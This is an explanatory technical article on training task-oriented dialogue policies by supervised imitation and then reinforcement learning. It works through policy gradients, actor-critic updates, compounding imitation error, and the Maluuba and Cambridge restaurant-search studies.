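# Two-stage training of dialogue policies: supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning

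## How a dialogue policy works and why it is trained in two stages

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps a person complete a task, such as booking a table or finding a train, through conversation. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Ni, Young and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from the open-domain chatbot, which converses without a particular task to complete. The *dialogue policy* is the component that chooses the system's next action, such as asking another question, making an offer or confirming what the user said, based on the system's record of the conversation so far. Engineers traditionally wrote policies by hand, often as flow charts. Since 2016, many research groups have instead used a *policy network*, a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action.

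Training usually runs in two stages. In the *supervised stage*, the network learns to reproduce the system's side of example conversations, known as *demonstrations*. In the *reinforcement stage*, it takes part in new conversations, receives a score for them, and shifts its probabilities towards the actions that scored well. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) describes this order as typical of the field. The two methods are combined because each works rather badly alone.

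### One enquiry, from speech to reply

Suppose a caller to a restaurant information line says she wants Italian food and asks which part of town the restaurant is in. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, or more often into several competing guesses. An understanding component then maps the text to an intent (here, an enquiry) and to values for *slots*, the named fields the task needs filled, such as food type, area and price range.

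"Italian" and "Indian" sound alike on a bad phone line, so a sensible system keeps a *belief state*, a set of probabilities for what the user wants, instead of committing to one reading. A tracking component updates these probabilities after every turn. *Policy Networks with Two-Stage Training for Dialogue Systems* (Fatemi, El Asri and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which Italian has probability 0.85, Indian has 0.10, and the remaining 0.05 is for the possibility that the user didn't mention food. A separate entry gives a 0.95 probability that the user wants to know the area.

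The policy takes the belief state as input and picks an action. In the Cambridge restaurant system that Su, Gašić and colleagues built for *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016), the main actions are to request a missing detail, offer a venue, confirm something, ask the user to select between two values, or say goodbye. If the policy chooses to confirm the food type, it has decided only the kind of reply and the slot. The value, Italian, is the most probable food type in the belief state, and a language generator produces a sentence asking the user whether she wants Italian food. She says yes, the tracker raises the probability of Italian to perhaps 0.98, and on the next turn the policy chooses to offer a venue. A database lookup then takes the most probable value for each slot that constrains the search, finds a matching venue, and passes its name and area to the generator.

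The confirming question cost a turn. Had the policy offered a restaurant straight away, most callers would have finished sooner, and about one in ten would have heard about an Italian restaurant when they wanted an Indian one. Choosing well between those options, at every turn and every level of uncertainty, is the policy's whole job. (Some systems fold several of these components into a single network. Zhang and colleagues observed in 2020 that most commercial systems kept them apart, because separate modules are more stable and easier to interpret.)

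### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for this. The *state* is the situation in which the system must act. Strictly, the true state includes what the caller really wants, which the system cannot observe, so the policy works from the belief state in its place. An *action* is one of the moves above. A *reward* is a number that scores a turn or a whole conversation, and the *return* from turn t is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end:

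R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for a little less.

Designers choose the reward, and they usually reward success and penalize length. For flight-booking conversations, Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, deducted 1 point for each system action before the end, added 100 if the user actually completed the task and another 100 if the user believed they had, and made smaller adjustments based on a questionnaire. Ten system actions followed by success on both counts would therefore return 190 before the questionnaire adjustments. A confirming question loses 1 point immediately but may prevent the loss of 200 several turns later. The return includes both effects, so the later benefit counts when the earlier decision is evaluated.

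If a policy always takes its top-ranked action, there is no way to tell whether another would have worked better. Training therefore includes *exploration*, in which the system deliberately tries other actions. In one common scheme, it picks a random action with a small probability ε and the top-ranked action otherwise. Exploration requires many conversations, and people are slow, expensive and easily annoyed, so researchers mostly train against a *user simulator*, a program that plays the user. By 2006, there were already enough statistical simulators built for this purpose for Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues to write a long survey of them. Simulated users differ from real ones, and a policy can pick up the simulator's peculiarities.

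### Where demonstrations come from

The oldest source is the Wizard-of-Oz session, in which a hidden person plays the system. Williams and Young, in *Using Wizard-of-Oz simulations to bootstrap Reinforcement-Learning-based dialog management systems*, recommended disguising the wizard's voice or running the words through a speech synthesiser, because people talk differently when they think they are talking to a machine. A second source is the developer, who writes sample conversations by hand. These examples are cheap and consistent, but they cover only the situations the developer thought of. The third source is the log of an earlier system talking to real users. Su and colleagues used 720 such conversations between paid callers and a system that already behaved well.

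All three limit how good the trained policy can be. A policy that copies an earlier system perfectly performs no better than that system. Wizards are more flexible but less consistent. In the 166 driving-directions conversations that Williams and Young analysed, 40.3% of visits were to states in which the wizard had done different things on different occasions. Some of that variation reflected database information missing from the transcripts, and some of it looked like random choice. The wizard also heard perfectly, so the data contained almost no guidance on what to do after a recognition error.

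### The two updates on one example

Write π(a|b) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in belief state b, and a* for the action in the demonstration. The supervised stage minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single demonstrated action comes down to

L = −log π(a*|b).

The loss is zero if the network assigns probability 1 to the demonstrated action, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Su and colleagues add up several of these losses because their network has separate outputs for the dialogue act, the slot to query and the details to mention.

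The reinforcement stage maximises the expected return, J. The basic *policy gradient*, the direction in which to move the network's parameters, is

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a|b) · R ].

For each action that the policy tried, the update raises the action's log-probability in proportion to the return that followed. In practice researchers subtract a *baseline* from R, usually an estimate of the return expected at that point. The difference is the *advantage*: how much better the action turned out than expected. (Actor-critic methods train a second estimator to supply the baseline.)

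In a given belief state, the policy might assign probabilities of 0.5 to request, 0.3 to offer and 0.2 to confirm. The network computes these probabilities by exponentiating a raw score for each action and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of log π(a|b) with respect to the raw score of action a is then 1 minus the current probability of a. With respect to the raw score of any other action, it is the negative of that action's current probability.

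If the demonstration contains "confirm", the pushes are −0.5 for request, −0.3 for offer and 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 for confirm. If instead the policy sampled "offer" and the return fell 0.6 below the baseline, the raw pushes are −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, and multiplying by the advantage of −0.6 gives +0.30, −0.42 and +0.12. The table shows each update applied separately to the same starting point, with a step size of 1 to make the changes visible. Real training takes far smaller steps and backpropagates the pushes to the network's weights.

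| Action | Probability at the start | Push: "confirm" in the demonstration | Probability after | Push: "offer" sampled, advantage −0.6 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.31 | +0.30 | 0.61 |
| Offer | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.23 | −0.42 | 0.18 |
| Confirm | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.46 | +0.12 | 0.21 |

Training on the demonstration more than doubled the probability of confirming and reduced the loss from 1.61 to 0.78, because a demonstration identifies a good action. A return only evaluates the action the policy took, so the update from the disappointing offer lowered the probability of "offer" and divided the difference among the other actions according to how probable they already were. Most of it went to "request", although the conversation had provided no evidence about that action. If confirming was the right move, the policy will need many more conversations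 to discover it.

A supervised update that lowers −log π(a*|b) moves the parameters along ∇ log π(a*|b). This is a policy-gradient update with the demonstrated action in place of the sampled one and a weight of 1 in place of the advantage. One network can therefore take both kinds of training without any change to its structure. Fatemi and colleagues point out that networks that estimate the value of each action, the main alternative at the time, are not well suited to this, because a demonstration shows which action to take but not how much return to expect.

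The same pushes also show why a baseline doesn't change the average update. If every action the policy samples receives a weight of 1, the average push on "request" is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5, which is zero, and the pushes on the other two actions also average to zero. Subtracting a constant from every return therefore only makes the update less noisy. In the supervised stage, a constant weight of 1 can still train the policy because the actions come from the demonstrator. The states also come from the demonstrator, which is the source of the problems with imitation.

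### What imitation lacks

Cross-entropy loss scores each turn separately and ignores how it affects the rest of the dialogue, which is the first limitation that Su and colleagues list. The loss penalizes a policy for asking for the area before the price range if the demonstrator did the reverse, even though the difference is harmless. It may penalize offering the wrong restaurant no more heavily.

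Demonstrations also cover only a small part of the state space. Williams and Young represented their driving-directions task with roughly 10³³ possible states, and 45.9% of the visits in their data were to states that occurred only once. Henderson and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger flight-booking collection, where 61% of system turns were in states that never recurred. A policy in use will constantly meet situations that no demonstration contains. Neural networks generalise across similar states, which helps, but the network receives no correction where it generalises badly.

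Poor coverage and the policy's own mistakes feed each other. One wrong action leads to a conversation that the demonstrator would never have been in, where the policy is more likely to choose badly again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let J(π) here be the expected total cost of running policy π for T steps, J(π*) the demonstrator's cost, and ε the rate at which the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's. Then

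J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The bound assumes that the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1, that every mismatch counts as one full error, and that ε is an average over the states that the *demonstrator* visits. It grows with the square of T because there are T opportunities for a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps.

For a ten-turn conversation and a 2% error rate, the bound is 2 extra units of cost, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't affect later turns. This is a worst case, but mistakes do compound in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem by Kääriäinen in which each prediction depends on the one before. The paper's formula for this problem gives 0.98 expected mistakes at the same length and error rate,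 nearly five times the 0.2 expected if mistakes didn't compound.

It is less clear how much of this applies to restaurant search. Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound, uTε, for a policy whose error rate ε holds on the states it visits itself, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost. If the demonstrator could recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to length. A caller who hears about the wrong restaurant will generally say so, and the conversation recovers, but a mistakenly cancelled flight is harder to undo.

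Later theoretical work is also more favorable to imitation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding error as more benign with discrete actions than in continuous control such as robotics, because switching to logarithmic loss may be enough to remove the extra penalty for long tasks. Dialogue policies already train with this loss. The quadratic bound is therefore best read as a warning that a low error rate on recorded conversations does not guarantee good performance in live ones, rather than as a forecast for any particular system.

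The milder bound suggests fixing this by training on the states that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, runs the policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state it visited, adds the answers to the data and retrains. For dialogue, an expert must annotate every new batch of conversations. The reinforcement stage also trains on the policy's own conversations, but it needs only a score for each.

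### What learning from scratch lacks

Trial and error handles consequences and visits the right states, but the first problem with skipping the supervised stage is that users have to put up with the system's early mistakes. A network with random weights chooses more or less random actions, and it needs many failed conversations before it chooses better ones. Su, Budzianowski and colleagues consider unacceptable early performance inevitable for a system that learns this way from its users, whatever the algorithm (*Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management*, 2017). Fatemi and colleagues say that earlier systems typically needed several thousand conversations. Other researchers had reduced this to a few hundred by 2013, but only by simplifying the states and actions by hand and forbidding moves known to be bad. Su and colleagues remarked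 in 2016 that most companies still wrote their policies by hand to keep them stable.

Training with a simulator avoids exposing real users to a bad policy, but random exploration may still never complete the task. Suppose a task requires five particular actions in order, and the system has 14 actions to choose from. A uniformly random policy gets the sequence right about once in 540,000 attempts. If the reward arrives only on completion, every failed attempt returns zero. When all attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the gradient gives no direction for improving the policy. Random exploration is more likely to succeed in restaurant search, where many different orders of questions lead to a suitable table, than in longer tasks with stricter ordering. Henderson and colleagues, whose system had 74 possible actions, judged exploration with simulated users to be intractable unless the search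 started from a good policy and stayed within limits.

Starting with supervised learning addresses both difficulties. The first users talk to a policy that already behaves roughly like the demonstrator. Exploration also begins with conversations that often succeed, where small variations produce differences in return that the policy can learn from.

### Work before 2016

Researchers had combined supervised and reinforcement learning before 2016. Henderson and colleagues trace reinforcement learning for dialogue to Levin and Pieraccini in 1997. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) treated dialogue design as an optimisation problem over states, actions and costs. They divided the work differently from later researchers, using supervised learning to fit a model of the user and then reinforcement learning to find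 a strategy against that simulated user. On an air-travel task, the learned strategy behaved similarly to those that several research groups had designed by hand.

Williams and Young applied supervised learning to the policy itself. Their decision tree, trained on the wizard's choices, predicted the wizard's action and its details in 72.9% of turns, against 53.9% for a set of 30 handwritten rules. Most of what it learnt came from 30 to 40 conversations. They intended the tree as a starting point for reinforcement learning but left that stage to future work. In *Using logistic regression to initialise reinforcement-learning-based dialogue systems* (2006), Rieser and Lemon initialised a reinforcement-learning system with a statistical model of how wizards ask for clarification. In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, they later compared the reinforcement-trained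 strategy with a supervised copy of average wizard behaviour. This is a good design because the difference between the two measures what the second stage added beyond imitating the data.

Henderson and colleagues used supervised and reinforcement learning together on a fixed collection of conversations, with no exploration. Reinforcement learning trained the policy to increase reward, while supervised learning kept it away from states and actions with too little data. The hybrid beat either method alone and improved on the average policy of the systems in the collection by 10%. These results come from a simulator built from another part of the same collection, so gaps in the data could affect both the policy and its test. Evidence from a separate trial with real users partly eases this concern. Henderson and colleagues report that the measures they used (details collected, details confirmed,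 number of turns) correlated strongly with task completion in that trial. *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*, by Lemon, Georgila and Henderson, describes the trial, which recorded 180 conversations with 18 people.

Both the model and the example to follow changed in 2016. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had trained a policy network first on expert games and then by reinforcement learning, and both Fatemi and colleagues and the Cambridge group cited it as the precedent for their method. The analogy is limited because a Go program can play itself millions of times under rules that a computer reproduces exactly, while a dialogue policy needs somebody to talk to. Zhang and colleagues identify the cost of using real people as the difference between dialogue and Go or video games as reinforcement learning problems.

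## Restaurant search at Maluuba: supervised learning followed by actor-critic training

Fatemi and colleagues at Maluuba Research in Montreal wanted to train a restaurant-search policy without the usual manual simplifications: a coarse grid for the belief state, a few general actions whose details came from rules, and lists of actions forbidden in particular states. They replaced the grid and the rules with a neural network that works directly on the tracker's probabilities. They also argued that supervised learning on recorded conversations makes the lists of forbidden actions unnecessary. Their evidence that the supervised stage speeds up learning is fairly good, but their evidence that it makes the lists unnecessary is much weaker.

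### The task

The recorded conversations came from a public competition in tracking what callers want, which Henderson, Thomson and Williams describe in *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (2014). Paid callers phoned several automated systems and looked for restaurants by area, food type and price range. Fatemi and colleagues used 2,118 of these calls, which is the combined size of the competition's training set (1,612) and development set (506). Engineers had written the policies behind all of those calls by hand, so the demonstrations came from rules. The systems' speech recognisers got 26.4% of the words wrong in the training set and 31.9% in the development set.

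At each turn, the new policy received 31 continuous values and two discrete ones. The discrete values were the turn number and the number of restaurants that the database had returned. The continuous values were all probabilities:

- the two most likely values of each slot that the caller could use to narrow the search
- whether the caller wanted to know each of eight details, such as the address or phone number
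- whether the caller had just performed each of 15 acts, such as saying yes or asking for an alternative.

(The paper names three search slots, which would give only 29 probabilities. The total comes to 31 if the restaurant's name is a fourth, as it is in the competition's data.)

The policy had 11 actions. It could offer a restaurant or ask the caller to repeat. For each of area, food type and price range, it could ask the caller to give a value, confirm one, or choose between two.

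The system lost 0.03 points each turn. It gained 1 point if, in fewer than 30 turns, the simulated caller got every detail she wanted about a restaurant that met all her constraints. It lost 1 point if the conversation ran out of turns or if the caller hung up, which she did whenever the system offered a restaurant that broke any of her constraints.

A success and a hang-up therefore differ by 2 points. Ignoring discounting, a question that lowers the score by 0.03 is worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct offer by more than 1.5 percentage points. Confirming is therefore clearly worthwhile when the system is 85% sure the caller said "Italian". Real callers often correct a wrong offer instead of hanging up, so the hang-up rule probably makes the policy more cautious than they need it to be. A conversation that fails after 30 turns scores about −1.9, while a wrong offer on the first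 turn scores −1.03, so when success is unlikely, the policy scores higher by provoking a hang-up than by continuing to try.

### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic training pairs the policy network (the actor) with a *value network* (the critic). The value network estimates V(b), the return to expect from belief state b if the current policy continues. Training on one turn works as follows:

1. The policy network converts the belief state b into 11 probabilities, and the system takes an action a.
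2. The simulated caller responds, the tracker produces a new belief state b′, and the system receives a reward r.
3. The value network estimates V(b) and V(b′), which give the *temporal-difference error*, δ = r + γV(b′) − V(b).
4. An update to the value network moves V(b) towards r + γV(b′).
5. An update to the policy network moves its parameters along δ ∇ log π(a|b).

The temporal-difference error δ is the difference between two forecasts of the return for the same conversation. V(b) is the forecast before the action, and r + γV(b′) is the forecast one turn later, after the caller has replied. If the value network is accurate, the average δ for an action equals its advantage, so δ can replace the advantage in the policy gradient. This avoids training another network to estimate each action's return. It also makes the update less noisy, because chance events several turns later no longer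 affect how an action is credited. However, any error in V directly affects the policy's update.

Fatemi and colleagues trained the value network with two techniques from deep Q-learning, their comparison method. *Experience replay* stores past turns and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive turns of one conversation are too similar. A *target network* is a copy of the value network, updated only at intervals. It supplies V(b′), so the target doesn't shift with every update to the value network.

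Suppose the value network gives V(b) = 0.6 when Italian has a probability of 0.85, and set γ to 1, since the paper doesn't state a discount factor. The policy asks for confirmation, the caller says yes, and V rises to 0.8:

δ = −0.03 + 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.17.

If the policy instead offers an Italian restaurant to a caller who wanted Indian food, she hangs up. The conversation is over, so there is no later return to estimate and V(b′) is zero:

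δ = −0.03 − 1 + 0 − 0.6 = −1.63.

The hang-up produces an error nearly ten times as large, and the policy's update is proportional to the error. In the earlier three-action example, with probabilities of 0.5 for "request", 0.3 for "offer" and 0.2 for "confirm", and a step size of 1, the successful confirmation raises the probability of "confirm" from 0.20 to 0.24. The hang-up cuts "offer" from 0.30 to 0.06 and raises "request" to 0.75, although the same offer would have been right for 85% of callers in that belief state.

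Fatemi and colleagues describe a large advantage as acting like a large learning rate. The damage from an overly large update can last because the changed policy also generates the next conversations. If the policy almost never makes an offer, those conversations provide little evidence that offers work. The value network is also badly wrong early in training, so some of the largest errors are uninformative.

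Their remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Smaller weights tend to keep the raw scores of the actions closer together, which makes extreme probabilities less likely. This is an indirect fix, since it sets no limit on how far a single update can move the policy. (The Cambridge group later imposed such a limit, called a trust region.)

### Starting both networks from recordings

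Fatemi and colleagues first trained the policy network with supervised learning on the actions in the recorded calls. The recordings contain no estimates of future return to use as training targets for the value network, so the researchers trained that network by *batch reinforcement learning*, which applies reinforcement-learning updates to a fixed set of conversations.

This difference matters when a recorded conversation went badly. Suppose the old system made an offer too early and the caller gave up. Cross-entropy training makes the new policy more likely to repeat the early offer. The value network's update correctly lowers V for the belief state just before the offer, and further passes through the data lower V for the states that led there. A value network trained only on successful calls would predict a high return for almost every state, and the first failures in live training would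 produce very large negative errors.

One weakness is that the recordings show the returns of the old hand-written policies, while the value network has to evaluate an imperfect copy of them. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, raise this problem for robots and train the critic on fresh runs of the copied policy instead. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, pretraining both the policy and the critic this way improved sample efficiency by an average of 30.9% over pretraining the policy alone, although three tasks didn't benefit. The Maluuba method doesn't need those extra runs, but it leaves the mismatch in place.

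Researchers who train language models to reason have met the same initialisation problem. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, a 2025 paper on a widely used actor-critic algorithm, traces a collapse in the length of a model's answers to a badly initialised value network, which biased the advantages. It proposes training the value network first on the output of a fixed policy. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the same temporal-difference error with γ = 1 and do this initial training on pooled attempts from policies of different strengths. The wider mix improved the value network's predictions early in reinforcement learning. This supports the Maluuba group's decision to keep mediocre conversations for the value network, although long mathematical answers are very different from restaurant calls.

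### How much faster the policy learnt

The main comparison was with deep Q-networks. A *deep Q-network* outputs an estimated return Q(b, a) for each action, and the system normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves Q(b, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, r + γ max Q(b′, a′). Taking the maximum tends to produce overestimates. If two actions are both worth 0.5 and the network estimates them at 0.4 and 0.6, the maximum is 0.6. A double deep Q-network reduces this bias by choosing the next action with one set of weights and evaluating it with another.

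Fatemi and colleagues report how many simulated conversations each method needed before its performance levelled off:

| Method | Training on recorded calls | Simulated conversations to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-networks | None | 10,000 |
| Actor-critic | None | 6,000 |
| Actor-critic | Batch reinforcement learning | 5,000 |
| Actor-critic | Supervised and batch reinforcement learning | 3,000 |

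With batch reinforcement learning alone, training took 1,000 fewer conversations, and supervised training reduced the number by another 2,000. Q-networks given the same batch training still did worse than the actor-critic method.

A human expert had rated the system's decisions in all 2,118 calls on a scale from 0 to 3. Supervised training on the 706 calls with the top rating worked about as well as training on the whole set. Fatemi and colleagues explain that many individual actions in the lower-rated calls were still appropriate. That is plausible, but the top-rated set was also only a third the size, so the effects of better examples and less data may have cancelled out. A third run on 706 randomly chosen calls would have separated the two effects. The paper's description also suggests that the value network in the 706-call run saw only top-rated calls. If so, the experiment provides no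 evidence that bad conversations helped the value network, even if the argument for including them is sensible.

The exact reduction in training time is uncertain. Fatemi and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated each training run, and in their first experiment they tested the policy only after every 1,000 conversations. If they kept that schedule, 3,000 and 5,000 conversations are only two tests apart. Their curves show average reward and conversation length but no success rate. The simulator was also built from the same competition data as the demonstrations, so its callers probably resembled the recorded ones more closely than new real callers would. Still, halving the training time is a large effect, and I don't expect these problems to account for all of it.

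The paper's other comparison, with a Gaussian-process method, is weaker. A *Gaussian process* estimates an action's return from the returns in similar stored states, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. To keep the computation manageable, Fatemi and colleagues ran it on the coarse grid, which replaces each pair of probabilities with the nearest of five fixed pairs, so beliefs of (0.85, 0.10) and (0.75, 0.25) both become (0.8, 0.2). On this grid, the Gaussian process took twice as many conversations to converge as a deep Q-network.

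Su and colleagues argued in 2017 that this version of the Gaussian process performed relatively poorly because it did not use its uncertainty estimates to guide exploration. Those estimates are a large part of the method's appeal, because they direct exploration towards actions whose value is still unclear. When Su and colleagues used them, the Gaussian process learnt quickly and stayed fairly stable. A deep Q-network also learnt quickly but was very unstable at some points. The Maluuba result therefore doesn't establish that deep networks need fewer conversations than Gaussian processes. The objection doesn't affect the table above, which includes only neural networks.

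### Whether imitation keeps the policy to valid actions

Fatemi and colleagues also claim that after supervised training the policy "already selects only valid actions", which would make it safe to use with real users. They don't define a valid action or report how often the policy chose an invalid one. Plausible examples of invalid actions are confirming a food type before the caller has mentioned food, or asking the caller to choose between two values when there is only one candidate. Readers can't tell from an average reward how often the policy took such actions, because the penalty for a pointless question is only 0.03.

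Taken literally, the claim can't be true of the network's probabilities, because the output layer is a *softmax* (the exponentiate-and-divide calculation described earlier), which gives every action a probability above zero. If the invalid actions have a combined probability of 1% at each turn, a system that samples its actions will take at least one of them in about 8% of eight-turn conversations. The claim is more believable for a system that always takes the top-ranked action, since it avoids most of these mistakes. Such a system may still choose badly in a belief state unlike any in the recordings.

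Exploration adds many more, because in the experiments behind the table the system began by choosing a random action on half of its turns. Fatemi and colleagues had removed the three "select" actions from exploration to speed up learning, which left eight. If the random choice was uniform, it produced an offer on about 6% of turns at the start, or in about 18% of conversations over the first three turns, however good the policy network was. This does no harm with simulated callers, but a company with real customers would have to explore far less, and the figure of 3,000 conversations does not show how quickly the policy would learn with so little exploration.

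Removing the "select" actions was itself a small hand-made restriction, but it was the same in every state and applied only to exploration, so it required much less expertise than listing the forbidden actions for each situation. A bigger problem for the argument is that the actor-critic method also learnt this task from scratch without such lists. Fatemi and colleagues say the domain was simple enough not to need them, and they recommend supervised training as the replacement in more complex domains. They didn't test a more complex domain, so their experiment shows only that imitation speeds up learning in a simple one. It is not evidence that imitation can replace the lists where they are needed.

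The demonstrations also came from policies that engineers had already written by hand for the same task, so whatever the network learnt about which actions were sensible came from those rules. This is useful to a company replacing an old system, but a company starting a new service would still have to write rules or pay people to play the part of the system.

The reinforcement stage can also undo what the policy learned in the supervised stage, because its updates are based on the reward and contain no term that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations. If an invalid action happens to come before a success, its probability can rise. Microsoft's name dialler uses an action mask to set the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero.

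The study also provides little evidence about real users. Su and colleagues describe it as one of several run entirely in simulation with error-free input, but the recorded callers spoke to recognisers that got more than a quarter of their words wrong.

A better test of safety would measure how badly users fare while the policy is still learning. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed such a measure, the Risk Index, in *Affordable On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*, which used the same restaurant data. The index adds up the system's shortfall below a minimum acceptable success rate during training. If the minimum is 70% and the system succeeds only 50% of the time for 500 conversations, the index is 0.2 × 500 = 100. A policy that converges quickly after a terrible start can therefore score worse than a slower one that never falls far below the minimum. The convergence figures and final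 reward in the Maluuba paper would not show this difference.

There may also be a safer way to begin than supervised training on recordings. Chen (2017), in *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*, kept a rule-based policy available as a teacher during live learning and used the new policy's uncertainty to decide when to consult the teacher. In simulation, this was safer and more efficient than supervised training on a fixed set of conversations. The teacher can supply an action in situations that the recordings never covered.

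## The Cambridge restaurant system: tests with paid users and the early drop in success

Fatemi and colleagues tested their policy only with simulated callers. In 2016 a Cambridge University group connected a similar two-stage policy to a live telephone line for restaurant enquiries and paid people to call it. The results are encouraging, but the test was too small to establish that the reinforcement stage helped. The group's 2017 follow-up reported that the success rate fell before it rose when reinforcement learning began from the supervised policy, a problem the first paper hadn't mentioned. The most effective remedy in the follow-up was to keep training on the demonstrations.

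### The 2016 system in simulation

Su and colleagues divided their 720 demonstrations into 480 for training, 120 for deciding when to stop training and 120 for testing. The network had only 32 hidden units and about 2,600 weights. On the test conversations it predicted the type of action very well (an F-score of 97.7, where 100 is perfect) and the details to offer fairly well (92.5). It was weakest at predicting which slot to ask about (87.4). According to the paper, this was probably because speech recognition had worked well in the recorded calls, so the old system had made many offers and asked few questions. The supervised policy therefore had little practice at asking questions, which a system most needs to do when the line is bad.

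The researchers then tested it on simulated callers at several *semantic error rates*, meaning the share of user inputs that the simulator corrupts to imitate recognition and understanding errors. A successful conversation earned 20 points minus the number of turns. After 6,000 training conversations, success had risen by between 1 and 8 percentage points, depending on the error rate. The largest gains came at high error rates, where the policy had learnt to double-check what the caller wanted, as might be expected given that the demonstrations contained little guidance for those conditions. However, the policy was trained and tested on the same simulator, so some of the gain may come from adapting to that simulator's particular behaviour.

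### The test with paid users

For the live test, Su and colleagues recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They started from the same supervised policy and trained two copies of it in parallel on 200 conversations. They then switched learning off and collected another 110 conversations for evaluation. Callers rated 94.5% of conversations with the supervised policy as successful (standard error 2.2) and 98.2% after reinforcement learning (standard error 1.2).

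The standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 1.2²), or about 2.5 points. The improvement of 3.7 points is about 1.5 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The percentages and standard errors fit 110 evaluation conversations for each policy, which would mean six failures before reinforcement learning and two after it. If the two policies were equally good, eight failures would split at least that unevenly more than a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size would require about 400 conversations with each policy. The callers' quality ratings rose only slightly, from 3.97 to 4.04 out of 5, with a standard error of 0.12 on each.

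The supervised policy left little room for improvement, and 200 conversations is one-thirtieth of the training that produced gains of 1 to 8 points in simulation, so some of the 3.7-point gain is probably luck. The test better supports the more modest claim that a network trained on 480 recorded conversations can serve real callers well. It doesn't show how callers fared during the 200 training conversations.

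The training data were also cleaner than a company could expect. Su and colleagues kept a conversation only if the caller's rating agreed with an automatic check against the assigned task. This protected the policy from mistaken ratings, which would reward bad actions or punish good ones. The check was possible only because the researchers had told each caller what to look for. Ordinary customers have no assigned task, so a commercial system would have to learn from their ratings alone. Later work on booking assistants addressed this problem.

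In a later test, several times larger, Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues (2018) collected about 900 calls to three policies trained only in simulation, without demonstrations (*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces*). Success rates were 89.7%, 88.7% and 89.1%, which they rightly treat as indistinguishable. They also say that one policy earned considerably more reward than the Gaussian process (11.83 against 11.29), but with standard deviations near 8 and roughly 300 calls per policy, that gap is less than one standard error. There is stronger evidence that its conversations were shorter (5.98 turns against 6.61, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors).

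### Why success fell at first

The 2017 system had a larger network, with 268 inputs from the belief state, two hidden layers and 14 possible actions. Su and colleagues trained it on the same number of demonstrations, then used actor-critic learning with a simulator that had no recognition errors. They tested it on 600 conversations after every 200 training conversations. Its success rate at first fell below the supervised policy's, then passed it after about 400 training conversations.

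Their proposed explanation is that the weights that best reproduce the demonstrations may be very different from those that earn the most reward. Many settings of a network's weights can produce similar behaviour, and moving from one good setting to another may require passing through worse ones. The paper doesn't compare the weights or otherwise test this idea.

An untrained value network is at least as plausible a cause. Cross-entropy training adjusts only the policy, so the value network hasn't learned to predict how conversations usually turn out. Suppose its estimates all start near zero. The 2017 reward scheme subtracted 0.05 points for each turn and added 1 point for success. In a successful five-turn conversation, the first four actions would each have a temporal-difference error of about −0.05, and the last would have about +0.95. The update would make four sensible actions less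 likely and only the fifth more likely. Random starting estimates could do more damage, because their errors would be unrelated to the quality of the action.

*Policy Decorator* (2024), a paper on refining large pretrained policies, attributes the same kind of collapse to a randomly initialised value network. The network's noisy gradients push the policy away from its starting point, and if the reward comes only on success, a policy that no longer succeeds has little to relearn from. Pretraining the value network only on demonstrations did not help much when they contained no failures. It might not help much in the Cambridge case either, because the demonstrations there came from a system that behaved well. Fatemi and colleagues, by contrast, trained their value network on recorded calls of mixed quality.

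Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied such drops in more detail outside dialogue, in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. They distinguish *unlearning*, a fall in performance from which the policy may recover, from *forgetting*, which makes recovery nearly impossible. The Cambridge drop was unlearning. On a simulated robot-kitchen task, they saw two standard algorithms fall to almost 0% success and stay there when fine-tuned without the old data. One, CQL, had learnt deliberately low value estimates for unfamiliar actions. Using these estimates as training targets for the new experience lowered other estimates too. The other, IQL, keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour instead, but its value estimates also fell when fine-tuning began.

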